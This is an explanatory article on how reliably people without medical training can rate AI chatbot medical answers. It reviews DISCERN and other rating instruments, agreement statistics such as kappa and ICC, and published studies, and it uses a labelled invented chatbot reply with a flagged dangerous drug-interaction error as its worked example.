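# Can lay evaluators reliably rate the quality of AI medical answers?

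## What would count as rating a medical answer reliably?

A lay evaluator, or lay rater, is a person without medical training who judges a medical text or answer. Researchers have studied such judgements since the 1990s, first for leaflets and websites and more recently for the answers of AI chatbots. Much of the older work uses instruments, which are fixed lists of questions with a scoring rule. One widely used instrument, DISCERN (1999), has 16 questions for rating written information on treatment choices. How reliable a lay rating is depends on which quality of the text the rater is judging and what the rating has to match.

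A man has taken simvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol, for years. His doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection, and he asks a chatbot whether he can keep taking both. The chatbot replies that statins and antibiotics can generally be taken together, that he can stay on his usual dose, that mild muscle aches are common and harmless, and that he should call his doctor if anything worries him. The reply is friendly and uses only familiar words, and he has to decide whether it is a good answer.

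Taking clarithromycin with simvastatin is dangerous. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the liver enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so the statin builds up in the blood and the risk of muscle damage rises. In the rare severe form, rhabdomyolysis, muscle fibres break apart and release their contents, which can injure the kidneys and is occasionally fatal. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, a patient who really needs clarithromycin must stop simvastatin for the length of the course. Medsafe (2014), the New Zealand medicines regulator, counted 14 reports since 2000 of harm linked to this type of interaction. All 14 patients died. Seven died from the reaction itself, and simvastatin may have contributed to the other seven deaths.

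If the man had been taking rosuvastatin, a different statin, the advice to carry on as usual would have been correct. The reply could be worded the same way in both cases, but whether it is correct depends on drug interactions listed in a table he has probably never seen.

### The qualities inside "good"

A text is accurate if its medical statements are true according to the best evidence, and the four-sentence reply is not. Coverage is how much of a guideline's advice on the matter a text includes. If the chatbot had written only "stop simvastatin while you take clarithromycin", its answer would have been accurate, but its coverage would have been low. The pharmacists' guidance also includes when to restart the statin (usually as soon as the antibiotic course ends), an alternative antibiotic that can be taken with statins (azithromycin), and the warning signs of muscle damage, which are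 unexplained muscle pain, tenderness, weakness and dark urine. High coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a long answer that includes nearly all of this advice can still name the wrong drug.

Clarity is separate from accuracy and completeness. An explanation built on CYP3A4 and the liver transporter OATP1B1 could be accurate and complete but too technical to be useful to most patients. Usefulness, which researchers often call actionability, also requires giving the patient a step he can take. The sentence "the risk varies between statins and needs managing" is true and easy to read, but it doesn't tell the man in his kitchen what to do with the two boxes of tablets he is holding.

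Researchers who evaluate chatbots divide quality roughly along these lines, though seldom in exactly the same way. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, defined six qualities: accuracy, clarity, completeness, nuance, safety, and whether the answer sends the patient to a doctor when it should. To avoid overwhelming the psychiatrists who rated the same answers, they dropped clarity and folded nuance into completeness for that group. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes counselling, uses another set of six, including guideline adherence, personalization and empathy. Its raters had instructions not to mark down a good explanation for lacking next steps if the question did not call for any. "Completeness" in one study may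 therefore include things that another study scores under a different name, and overall scores from two studies can differ for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Some of these definitions also require expert knowledge. In *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical answers in several languages, raters score completeness from 1 to 5 using a reference answer that experts have verified. An answer can still earn a 5 if it leaves out details the question did not need, but it gets a 2 if it "omits major clinically important information". To apply that rule, a rater must know which details matter. The man with the two boxes cannot notice that his chatbot's reply lacks the warning about dark urine unless he already knows about that warning.

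Many evaluations use one overall judgement instead. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had lay participants rate the credibility of each piece of advice on a single five-point item. This is quick and natural, and it suits a study of trust. But it has a weakness as a measure of accuracy, because each rater decides privately how much weight to give the tone, the clarity and the medical content.

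### Who does the rating

Patients do most of the rating of AI medical answers, usually without thinking of it as rating. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, such as working out what is causing a symptom, learning about treatments or deciding whether to see a doctor. A patient rates an answer by deciding what to do next, and often nobody else rates or checks it.

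Companies train models partly on other ratings, which come from paid annotators who compare answers and from users who mark replies as good or bad. One rater's mistake can therefore affect the answers other people get. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot fully check themselves. Developers also consult experts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians on realistic health scenarios and on rubrics, which are lists of specific points that an answer should or should not contain, usually written by an expert for one question.

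Hish and colleagues note that evaluations of medical answers frequently rely on raters who are not clinicians, which has raised concern that the evaluations overstate safety. One way for researchers comparing systems to address this is to give each group of raters only the questions it can plausibly answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 chatbot answers. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm, logical consistency and the urgency of the advice. The lay group scored ease of understanding, actionability and trustworthiness. The division is not quite clean, since rating an answer as trustworthy partly involves guessing that it is accurate.

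### Agreement and truth

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings, or ratings by different people, agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, here the accuracy of the medical answer. Researchers can calculate reliability from the ratings alone, but to assess validity they need to compare the lay ratings with a reference standard, meaning a guideline or expert judgement.

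The standard for simvastatin with clarithromycin is about as firm as medicine offers. *Simvastatin* (2012), from the UK medicines regulator's Drug Safety Update, and a US simvastatin label published by the FDA both list the pair as contraindicated, meaning that doctors should not combine the two. The documents differ on diltiazem, a drug for high blood pressure and angina. The British table allows up to 20 mg of simvastatin a day with it, while the American label allows only 10 mg. A chatbot answer that gives 20 mg as the limit is therefore right by the British standard and wrong by the American one, and so is a lay rater who approves it.

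Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong. If ten people without medical training read the four-sentence reply, all ten might well approve it. Many of them will have taken an antibiotic alongside a regular tablet without harm, and they would see nothing in the wording to make them doubt the reply. Their perfect agreement would come from a shared belief that is false in this case.

The same thing can happen to good advice. One reply that Landrum and colleagues prepared advised a person with chest discomfort to treat acid reflux, in a case where the details made a heart attack unlikely. They classed this advice as accurate but counterintuitive. If readers all assume that chest discomfort calls for an ambulance, they could all mark it down.

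Raters can also agree closely because their instrument covers features that are easy to check. Keselman, Arnott Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information in a Changing Digital Ecosystem*, observe that many established guidelines for judging health information address features other than the content, such as the authority of the source and how current the page is. Two people will rarely disagree about whether a web page carries a date, but a recent date is poor evidence that the page is right about whether simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin.

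High reliability therefore does not prove validity. When reliability is low, though, a single lay rating is weak evidence of an answer's accuracy, because raters often give opposite verdicts on the same answer, and at least one of them must be wrong each time.

### Kappa, correlation and the ICC

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, but it overstates their reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each read 100 chatbot answers, each call 90 of them good and 10 bad, and give the same verdict on 84. Two people who handed out 90 "goods" and 10 "bads" at random, without reading the answers, would both say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time on average, only two percentage points less than the raters who read the answers.

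Kappa is agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters actually achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure is fair, because the pair's ratings would be little help in picking out bad answers. With these totals, the 84 agreements must consist of 82 answers that both raters called good and only 2 that both called bad. Each rater called ten answers bad, and the other rater called eight of those ten good.

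Kappa also depends on how the verdicts split between good and bad. If each rater had called 50 answers good and 50 bad, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.68. A kappa therefore means little without the share of answers that each rater approved.

Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores on a scale, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It isn't affected by whether one set is higher overall. Suppose a physician gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points out of 5, and a lay rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 3, the lay rater passes all three answers and the physician passes only one. Correlation is still the sensible choice when two groups have scored different things, and Afolabi and colleagues use it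 to compare the physicians' scores with the lay group's.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rated rather than the raters. In its usual form, for absolute agreement, it is lower when raters differ in level, and for the physician and the lay rater above it is 0.33. The ICC is easy to misread because researchers can calculate it for one rater or for the average of a panel. If a fifth of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between answers, and the rest from raters who are strict, lenient or careless, the ICC for one rater is 0.2. Averaging ten raters cuts their part of the variation to a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.08, so the ICC of the average is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. Afolabi and colleagues use the averaged kind, written ICC(2,k), which describes the panel and is much less informative about any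 one member.

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If all ten raters believe that antibiotics and statins are always safe to take together, the resulting error stays in the average and counts as agreement in the ICC.

### How rare the errors are

A rater sorting accurate answers from inaccurate ones can miss an inaccurate answer or flag an accurate one. How much each mistake matters in practice depends on the base rate of error, which is the share of answers in the set that are inaccurate.

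If 50 of 1,000 answers (5%) are inaccurate, a fairly capable lay rater who catches 60% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will catch 30 bad answers, miss 20 and flag 95 good ones. About three in four of this rater's warnings are therefore false alarms. A second rater who approves everything without reading it gives the correct verdict on 950 answers, compared with 885 for the first. The second rater has a higher percentage of correct verdicts despite missing all 50 of the answers that could hurt someone.

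If the base rate is 50% and skill is unchanged, the capable rater now outperforms the rater who approves everything, with 750 correct verdicts against 500. The capable rater catches 300 bad answers, misses 200 and flags 50 good ones, so six in seven warnings are correct. A study in which half the answers are deliberately wrong can therefore make lay raters look far more useful than they would be with a chatbot that seldom errs. The figures to look for are the share of bad answers that raters catch and, separately, the share of good answers that they wrongly flag.

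Trusting a wrong answer can also do more harm than distrusting a correct one. The man with the chest infection loses ten minutes phoning a pharmacist if he doubts a correct answer, but believing the wrong one leads him to take simvastatin and clarithromycin together for the whole course.

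## What do the rating instruments ask?

Designers choose which qualities a rating instrument will measure and write a question for each. Someone without medical training should be able to answer these questions by reading the AI's response. A quality that no question covers cannot affect the score.

### DISCERN, question by question

Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues (1999) based the questionnaire in *DISCERN* on a random sample of patient information about heart attack, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, three conditions for which the evidence on treatment differs in strength. An expert panel drew criteria from the sample, tried a draft questionnaire on new material about the same conditions and then revised it. The panel included hospital specialists and general practitioners, but also self-help group representatives, a health journalist, a Plain English campaigner and one "health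 consumer" (Charnock, 1998, *The DISCERN Handbook*). Then 13 members of self-help groups and 15 information providers tested the questionnaire on leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. The self-help group members agreed with one another much less than the experts had.

Raters score each question in the University of Oxford's *DISCERN* questionnaire from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 2 to 4 for "partially". Questions 1 to 8, under the heading "Is the publication reliable?", ask whether the publication has clear aims, achieves them, and is relevant to the reader. They also ask whether it makes clear which sources the author used and how old the information is, whether it is balanced, and whether it lists further sources of help and refers to areas of uncertainty. "Reliable" here means trustworthy and does not refer to agreement between raters.

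Questions 9 to 15 cover how each treatment works, its benefits, its risks, what would happen without treatment, how treatment affects quality of life, whether there may be more than one option, and whether the text helps the reader discuss the decision with a doctor or family. Question 16 is an overall rating of the text.

The handbook leaves raters less room for interpretation. To get a 5 on question 4, which covers sources, a text needs references beside its main claims and matching entries in a list at the end. A leaflet with only a copyright date gets a partial score on question 5, because its sources need dates too. The rules for treatments are looser. A text gets a 5 on question 10 if it mentions any benefit, regardless of size, for each treatment it describes. The same rule applies to risks on question 11. On question 16, a text should get a 5 if it scored 4 or more on most of the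 other questions.

Charnock calls question 16 an "intuitive summary" and gives no rule for adding up the scores, but researchers often do so. *Assessing the quality of information provided on websites selling Kratom (Mitragyna speciosa)* totals the first 15 questions and reports an average of 36.95 out of 75 for 51 websites. *Assessment of the quality of patient-oriented information over internet on testicular cancer* counts all 16, for a maximum of 80. A text gets one point even for a question it fails, so the lowest possible totals are 15 and 16.

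None of DISCERN's 16 questions is about whether the statements in the text are true. Charnock writes that good information is accurate, but that DISCERN cannot test accuracy because that "would require checking against other sources", and the team wanted an instrument that people could use with only the leaflet in front of them. One of her sample sentences, "Side-effects include dizziness, muscle pain and insomnia", earns a 5 for describing risks. Nobody could check whether it is true, because it comes from an imaginary leaflet about an unnamed treatment.

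Later users have not always heeded the warning. *Cannabis for pain*, a survey of websites, repeats it, but *Large language models and child mortality*, an evaluation of chatbot answers, presents its DISCERN ratings under the heading "Reliability and accuracy".

### Benchmarks, seals and shorter checklists

Two years before the DISCERN paper, Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997) published *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. Researchers took from it four criteria, now called the JAMA benchmarks. A page meets them if it names its authors with their affiliations and credentials (authorship), lists its references (attribution), reveals who owns and pays for the site (disclosure), and gives dates (currency). Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto (2026), in *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*,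 still count the benchmarks among the most widely used instruments for online health information, along with DISCERN and a newer tool called QUEST.

Under the HONcode, readers only had to notice a seal, rather than score a website themselves. Website owners applied to the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva, and sites that met the code's eight principles could display the seal. The foundation's staff describe the scheme in Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler's *Evolution of Health Web certification through the HONcode experience* (2011). The foundation announced that it would shut down permanently on 15 December 2022. In *Chat GPT (31)*, a thread on the health-information forum HIFA, one member recalled that the foundation's director had warned him more than a year earlier that it might have to close for lack of funding. Researchers still apply the principles by hand, including to chatbots.

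*The QUEST for quality online health information* (Robillard, Jun and colleagues, 2018) condensed older instruments into seven items with a weighted total between 0 and 28. The items cover authorship, attribution, conflict of interest, currency, tone, and "complementarity", which is whether the text supports the care a doctor gives. Attribution has two items, one for whether the text refers to scientific studies and one for the type of study. A text that refers to a clinical trial, for example, earns points on the second item regardless of the trial's quality.

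Robillard and colleagues also ranked two sets of articles on Alzheimer's disease with QUEST, DISCERN, a HONcode questionnaire and a fourth checklist. The rankings resembled one another, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. These correlations support QUEST less than they appear to, because all four instruments give credit for sources and dates. A single investigator also applied all four to the same articles, so one overall impression could have made the scores more similar.

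A group at McMaster University in Canada wanted something quicker for a website on healthy ageing. Dobbins, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Tool That Assesses the Evidence, Transparency, and Usability of Online Health Information*, settled on 13 yes-or-no items:

- Six are about evidence. Do single studies inform the page? Do randomised trials, systematic reviews or best-practice guidelines? Does the page report the quality of the evidence and the strength of its recommendations?
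- Five are about transparency. Does each claim have a peer-reviewed source, and does the page name its author or editor with affiliations? Is any advertising labelled, is the page less than three years old, and can readers send feedback?
- Two are about use. Is the information easy to follow, and can the reader enlarge the text or have it read aloud?

Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach designed the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) for a narrower purpose, to help determine whether patients can understand a text and act on it (*An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability*). It covers word choice, the use of numbers, layout and pictures, which DISCERN deliberately leaves out. Raters mark each item "agree" or "disagree". *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for Printable Materials (PEMAT-P)* (2013), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ),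 instructs them to choose "agree" only if the feature is present 80% to 100% of the time, and one obvious lapse is enough for "disagree".

### What a rater has to know

Many of these items require little more than careful reading. Raters check whether a page has a date, a named author, a reference list or a telephone number for further help. DISCERN's questions on benefits and risks are nearly as easy to check, because the page only has to mention them.

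Balance, tone and ease of reading are matters of judgement, and sensible people can disagree about them, as can people in different circumstances. In one of the handbook's examples, a self-employed woman who lives alone is about to have an operation, and her factsheet assumes that every reader is a housewife whose husband will help during recovery. She should give it a 1 for relevance, and she is probably a better judge of that than her surgeon is.

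Other questions, such as whether a text describes all the reasonable options or lists the risks that matter, need medical knowledge, and the designers mostly left them out. Charnock tells raters not to use question 10 to decide whether a text covers every benefit. To satisfy question 14, a text only has to make clear that there may be another treatment, not fully describe the alternatives. A rater who has the questionnaire but not the handbook might easily think "Does it describe the risks of each treatment?" refers to all the important risks, which the rater would have no way to check.

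Dobbins and colleagues at McMaster discussed an item on accuracy but dropped it. Checking accuracy takes subject expertise and the ability to find and interpret the latest research, which they thought inappropriate to expect of members of the public. Some of their remaining items are still demanding, since a rater has to recognise a systematic review when a page cites one.

The method of choosing items also tended to favour features that raters can judge at a glance. Dobbins and colleagues set a minimum level of agreement between raters, which is reasonable if the aim is consistent scores, and removed an item on how much scrolling a page needs because it fell short. They reworded two other weak items and kept them because they considered them important.

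Leaving accuracy out of a rating instrument makes sense if the features it does rate tend to accompany accuracy. Breckons, Jones and colleagues (2008) state this assumption in *What Do Evaluation Instruments Tell Us About the Quality of Complementary Medicine*. A person without subject knowledge cannot assess accuracy, on this view, but sites with the usual signs of quality are likely to be accurate. An author who cites trials and dates the page may well have taken care over the facts too. Dobbins and colleagues rely on the same idea and call it a hypothesis that needs testing.

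### A dangerous answer with a high score

In this invented example, the man with the two boxes of tablets asks a chatbot about his treatment again and gets the longer reply below. One sentence in the reply is false and dangerous.

The sample answer below contains a dangerous error. Clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to levels that cause serious muscle damage, and Drug Safety Update says the two must not be taken together.

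> This answer is for adults who take simvastatin and have been prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection. It covers what each medicine does, whether you can take them together and what the alternatives are. It does not cover children.
>
> Simvastatin slows the liver's production of cholesterol, which lowers the risk of a heart attack. It can cause muscle aches. Clarithromycin stops bacteria from making proteins and clears many chest infections. It can cause nausea, diarrhoea and an odd taste in the mouth. According to Drug Safety Update, the two medicines do not affect each other, so you can keep taking simvastatin at your usual dose.
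>
> Azithromycin is a related antibiotic that works the same way and has similar benefits and side effects. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, you can take it with a statin. Some chest infections clear up without antibiotics, but untreated pneumonia can become dangerous. Doctors cannot always tell at first whether the cause is bacteria or a virus, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Either antibiotic may upset your stomach enough to keep you at home for a day or two.
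>
> You may want to ask your doctor how likely it is that you need an antibiotic, and what to do if you feel no better after three days. You can also call NHS 111 for advice.
>
> Sources: Drug Safety Update, *Simvastatin*, 2012; NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*.

The false sentence is the one that tells him to keep taking simvastatin. The bulletin it cites lists the combination as contraindicated. A rater who follows the handbook could score the reply like this:

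| DISCERN question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear aims | 5 | The opening gives the topic, the readers and the limits |
| 2. Achieves its aims | 5 | Every promised topic appears |
| 3. Relevant | 5 | It answers his question with steps he can take |
| 4. Clear sources | 3 | Two claims have a source, but several others have none |
| 5. Clear dates | 3 | Only one of the two sources has a date |
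| 6. Balanced | 4 | The tone is neutral, with two sources and an alternative |
| 7. Further help | 5 | It names a service and gives the number |
| 8. Uncertainty | 5 | The cause of the infection may be unclear |
| 9. How treatments work | 5 | All three medicines have an explanation |
| 10. Benefits | 5 | At least one for each medicine |
| 11. Risks | 5 | At least one for each medicine |
| 12. No treatment | 5 | It mentions both recovery and danger |
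| 13. Quality of life | 4 | One brief remark about staying at home |
| 14. More than one option | 5 | Azithromycin, or no antibiotic |
| 15. Shared decisions | 4 | Two questions to put to the doctor |
| **Total of 1 to 15** | **68 of 75** | |
| 16. Overall | 5 | 13 of the 15 scores are 4 or higher |

The reply loses seven points, none of them for the sentence that could injure him. The citation attached to that sentence helps its score on question 4, because the rater checks that a source is there but is not told to open it. If the chatbot had instead written "do not take them together, and stop simvastatin until you finish the antibiotic", the total would still be 68.

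A correct answer can score far lower. The advice "Stop simvastatin while you take clarithromycin" states no aims, sources or dates and describes no benefits, risks or alternatives. It would get a 1 on most questions and so a 1 overall. Charnock writes that a publication with that rating "is unlikely to be of any benefit and should not be used".

A pharmacist using the same questionnaire would probably notice the false sentence and mark the reply down for balance or overall quality, where the handbook allows personal judgement. That low score would come from the pharmacist's knowledge of the two drugs. A lay rater who looked up the bulletin would also find the error. Charnock wants sources on the page partly so that readers can check them, but DISCERN doesn't require raters to do so. The reply was contrived to fit the questions, so it shows only that a high score and a dangerous error can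 occur together. Measuring how often this happens in real texts requires studies that compare scores with accuracy.

The other instruments would be little better at detecting the false sentence. The same text would meet all four JAMA benchmarks if it appeared on a web page with a named author, a date and a statement of who owns the site. The false sentence might even raise the text's PEMAT score, because it is short, uses everyday words and tells the patient exactly what to do.

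### How few instruments lay people can use

In *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information on the internet*, Gagliardi and Jadad (2002) counted 98 awards and seals displayed on health websites over about five years. Of the 51 that were new since their previous review, 11 came from organisations whose own websites had stopped working, though their awards could still appear on health pages. Another 35 did not disclose their criteria. The remaining five gave some information about how they judged a site, but none reported any test of reliability or validity.

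Breckons and colleagues excluded instruments with undisclosed criteria. Of 39 instruments, only 12 had objective, closed questions that someone with no subject knowledge could answer without looking beyond the website. Some of the rejected instruments asked whether the authors were "reputable", which a reader would have to know already, or whether the graphics were attractive. Others used a scale from 1 to 5 without explaining what the scores meant.

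The 12 that remained had between 4 and 43 questions. Breckons and colleagues tried them on 12 websites about complementary medicine and breast cancer, and the combined ranking was sensible at the extremes. A cautious independent information site came first, and a site with exaggerated claims, whose owner sold a guide to alternative treatments, came last. Individual instruments were less dependable. The HONcode ranked a well-known cancer charity level with a company selling herbal medicines to people with cancer.

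Dobbins and colleagues built their own tool because they reviewed 585 articles and found no instrument that had fewer than 15 criteria, covered the quality of the evidence, had been tested for reliability and suited members of the public. Five instruments, including DISCERN, met two of these four conditions, but when the team tried them on real pages, each took too long or was too complex.

Bernstam, Shelton and colleagues (2005) report the largest count in *Instruments to assess the quality of health information on the World Wide Web*. They collected 273 instruments and asked which ones patients could use. Only 80 had public criteria, and 24 had ten items or fewer. Seven had only objective items. One of the seven consisted entirely of items on which raters agreed acceptably well (a kappa of at least 0.6). Another met the readability standard, which Dobbins and colleagues give as an eighth-grade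 reading level, but it was no longer available by 2018. No instrument in the collection met both the agreement and readability standards.

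## Do lay raters agree with one another?

The DISCERN team tested its questionnaire on professionals and on members of self-help groups, so the 1999 results show how well each group agreed. The team's measure was weighted kappa, which suits scores on a scale. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives a larger penalty to scores that are further apart. One common scheme squares the gap, so a one-point difference costs 1 and a four-point difference costs 16:

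weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues found that agreement on question 16, the overall rating, was highest in the expert panel (weighted kappa 0.53, 95% CI 0.48 to 0.59), lower among the 15 information providers (0.40, 0.36 to 0.43) and lowest among the 13 self-help group members (0.23, 0.19 to 0.27). The confidence intervals do not overlap, so this order is unlikely to be due to chance.

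A kappa of 0.23 is low. If it is treated as a correlation between two bell-shaped sets of scores, two self-help members would put a random pair of leaflets in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 63% for two information providers and 68% for two panel members, so even the experts would disagree on nearly a third of pairs.

Medical knowledge may not be the main reason the experts agreed more with one another. Charnock and colleagues link higher agreement to professional knowledge of consumer health information and to experience with DISCERN. The expert panel had plenty of both, since its members had written the criteria. The panel also rated different material from the other two groups, so the results are probably not fully comparable. Agreement varied from question to question in a similar way in all three groups, which suggests that some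 questions are hard for any rater to answer consistently.

Despite the low figure, the paper concludes that DISCERN is "a reliable and valid instrument". It says that "experienced users and providers of health information" can tell good publications from bad, and that patients should also benefit from the instrument, although training would help them use it better. The claim about experienced users is fair, but the claim about patients is a prediction, and a kappa of 0.23 gives little reason to rely on one untrained patient's overall rating.

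Later descriptions often leave out this caveat. The University of Oxford writes that "a wide range of users" can consistently understand and apply the criteria. According to *Quality of web-based information at the beginning of a global pandemic*, the literature suggests that the assessor's background and qualifications do not matter. *Large language models and child mortality* describes DISCERN as simple enough for non-experts to use without specialist input. Lay people can fill in the form, but their ratings may still differ.

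### Later tests of DISCERN

Most later tests involve two raters, usually with professional backgrounds. Rees, Ford and Sheard (2002), in *Evaluating the reliability of DISCERN*, compared two independent raters on 31 leaflets about prostate cancer treatment and found a kappa of 0.65 for overall quality, with a wide interval of 0.49 to 0.82. Shan, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version*, report a kappa of 0.53 for two health educators who rated 15 texts on lung cancer. These results match or exceed the 1999 panel's, but agreement between two colleagues is weak evidence of how well two patients would agree.

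Patients and carers serve as raters less often. In a 2009 Japanese study by Batchelor and Ohya, 15 medical staff and nine carers of children at an allergy clinic used DISCERN to rate pamphlets about asthma and eczema. As the study's agreement result, Shan and colleagues cite the average kappa among the experts, which was also 0.53.

In *The Brazilian Portuguese Version of the DISCERN Instrument*, Logullo, Torloni and colleagues (2019) recruited the largest group of lay raters, 126 first-year journalism students in São Paulo, none of them health professionals. The students all rated one text, a plain-language summary of a systematic review about treatments for giving up smoking. They worked alone, with the DISCERN questionnaire and its printed hints, and most needed about 20 minutes.

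In the first round the totals averaged 45.9 out of 80, with a standard deviation of 12.2. If the totals were roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of the students gave the text between 34 and 58 points. On Shan and colleagues' scale, 34 is "poor" and 58 is "good". The overall rating had a standard deviation of 1.23 points, compared with 1.41 for numbers picked at random from 1 to 5. Question 5, about dates, had the widest spread (1.55). It is less simple than it looks, because a text may give its own date but not those of its sources.

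By comparison, three specialists gave the first ChatGPT answer in *Evaluation of large Language models on pediatric asthma* totals of 58, 53 and 62.

Logullo and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.845, which is easy to mistake for agreement between students. They asked the students to rate the same text again a few weeks later and compared each student's two totals. Since there was only one text, none of the variation could come from differences between texts. The high ICC means that some students scored the text more generously than others, and that these differences persisted when they rated it again.

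Shan and colleagues mistook this figure for a kappa between raters. Partly on that basis, they tentatively suggested that raters with fewer medical qualifications agree better, though they acknowledged that the 1999 results suggest the opposite. The Brazilian result does not support their suggestion. The students were also less consistent on single questions. The ICC between their first and second answers was only 0.36 on whether the text describes the benefits of each treatment.

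### Tighter questions

Some disagreement comes from vague wording, which designers can fix. In *Usability of quality measures for online health information* (Bernstam, Sagaram and colleagues, 2005), two raters applied 22 popular criteria to 42 websites on complementary and alternative medicine, and their agreement was poor on eight of the criteria. The team then defined each criterion exactly, reduced the number of possible answers and specified where on the site to look. After these changes, agreement reached the team's threshold of 0.6 on 18 of the 22 criteria.

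One of the team's measures was PABAK, a kappa adjusted for features that nearly all sites have or nearly all lack. For yes-or-no ratings, it equals twice the observed proportion of agreement minus 1. The two raters in the earlier example agreed on 84 of 100 answers and had a kappa of only 0.11, but their PABAK would be 0.68. The adjustment is useful if kappa is low only because a feature is rare. It is less suitable for medical errors, because agreement on the many good answers can keep PABAK high even when raters disagree on the few bad ones.

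In April 2014, the McMaster team had pairs of raters from a group of eight apply ten yes-or-no items to 120 web pages and other resources on healthy ageing. Three items missed the minimum ICC of 0.60 that Dobbins and colleagues had set. The team reworded the items it kept, added four on research evidence, and tested the new version on 107 other resources in July 2015. The table gives the ICC for a single rater on the ten original items.

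| Item | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the quality of the evidence | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gives the strength of recommendations | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gives sources for each claim | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Names the author or editor, with affiliation | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Labels advertising | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Dates from the last three years | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Lets readers send feedback | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Needs little scrolling | 0.49 | dropped |
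| Is easy to follow | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Offers larger text or a screen reader | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Agreement on the author item doubled, which is plausible for a fact that raters can look up once they know what counts. The perfect score for "easy to follow" is more surprising, because how easy a page is to follow is partly a matter of taste. The raters may have developed a common standard, or almost every page may have passed, since the ICC is 1 even if both raters fail the same single page and pass all the others. Agreement on the sources item hardly improved, though in 2015 the item asked for peer-reviewed sources, which is harder to judge.

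Whether these raters count as lay people depends on whom they are meant to represent. All had a McMaster undergraduate degree or were in the final year of one. They had been rating pages for one to six months, at five to ten hours a week, and had training and a guidance document explaining every item. They settled disagreements by discussion, so each rater had many chances to learn how colleagues interpreted the items. Dobbins and colleagues call them "an established staff of trained raters" and recommend a further check with trainees or members of the public.

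The raters might still count as lay in medicine, but they had rated before. Their results are much more relevant to a company that trains paid annotators and gives them written rules than to a patient who reads one chatbot answer at home. The test also had no untrained comparison group, and the wording, the pages and perhaps the raters' experience all changed between 2014 and 2015, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

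### What a total can hide

For the complete McMaster tool, the ICC of the total score was 0.988 for a single rater, higher than the figures for most of the items, which ranged from 0.66 to 1. A total can be more consistent than its parts because disagreements on individual items can cancel out. For example, if one rater gives a page credit for its author but not its sources, and another does the reverse, their totals match even though they disagree on both items.

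The McMaster rating also gives extra weight to research evidence. Raters agreed perfectly on three of the six evidence items in 2015, which raises agreement on the total score but not on the weaker items.

With DISCERN too, raters agree well on the total score but poorly on some of the questions. Dobbins and colleagues cite a 2003 test by Ademiluyi, Rees and Sheard in which the total had an ICC of 0.823, while agreement on the questions about evidence ranged from 0.102 to 0.541. *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German* (McCool, Wahl and colleagues, 2015) reports kappas for all 16 questions. Two raters with backgrounds in medicine and public health scored 20 brochures. The total had an ICC of 0.81, and kappa was 0.90 for further sources of help and 0.89 for clear aims, but only 0.34 for the benefits of treatment and 0.14 for quality of life.

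Kappa was 0 on question 12, about going without treatment. According to McCool and colleagues, no brochure covered the subject and every rating was the lowest score. Kappa can't measure agreement when the ratings don't vary, so the 0 doesn't mean the raters disagreed.

The same two raters also used EQIP, an instrument that covers language and design as well as content. Their agreement was no better than chance on medical jargon (kappa 0) and worse than chance on tone (kappa −0.21). McCool and colleagues suggest that a rater with medical training and one from public health may disagree about what counts as jargon. A lay rater might disagree with both, and the lay rater's opinion of jargon arguably matters most.

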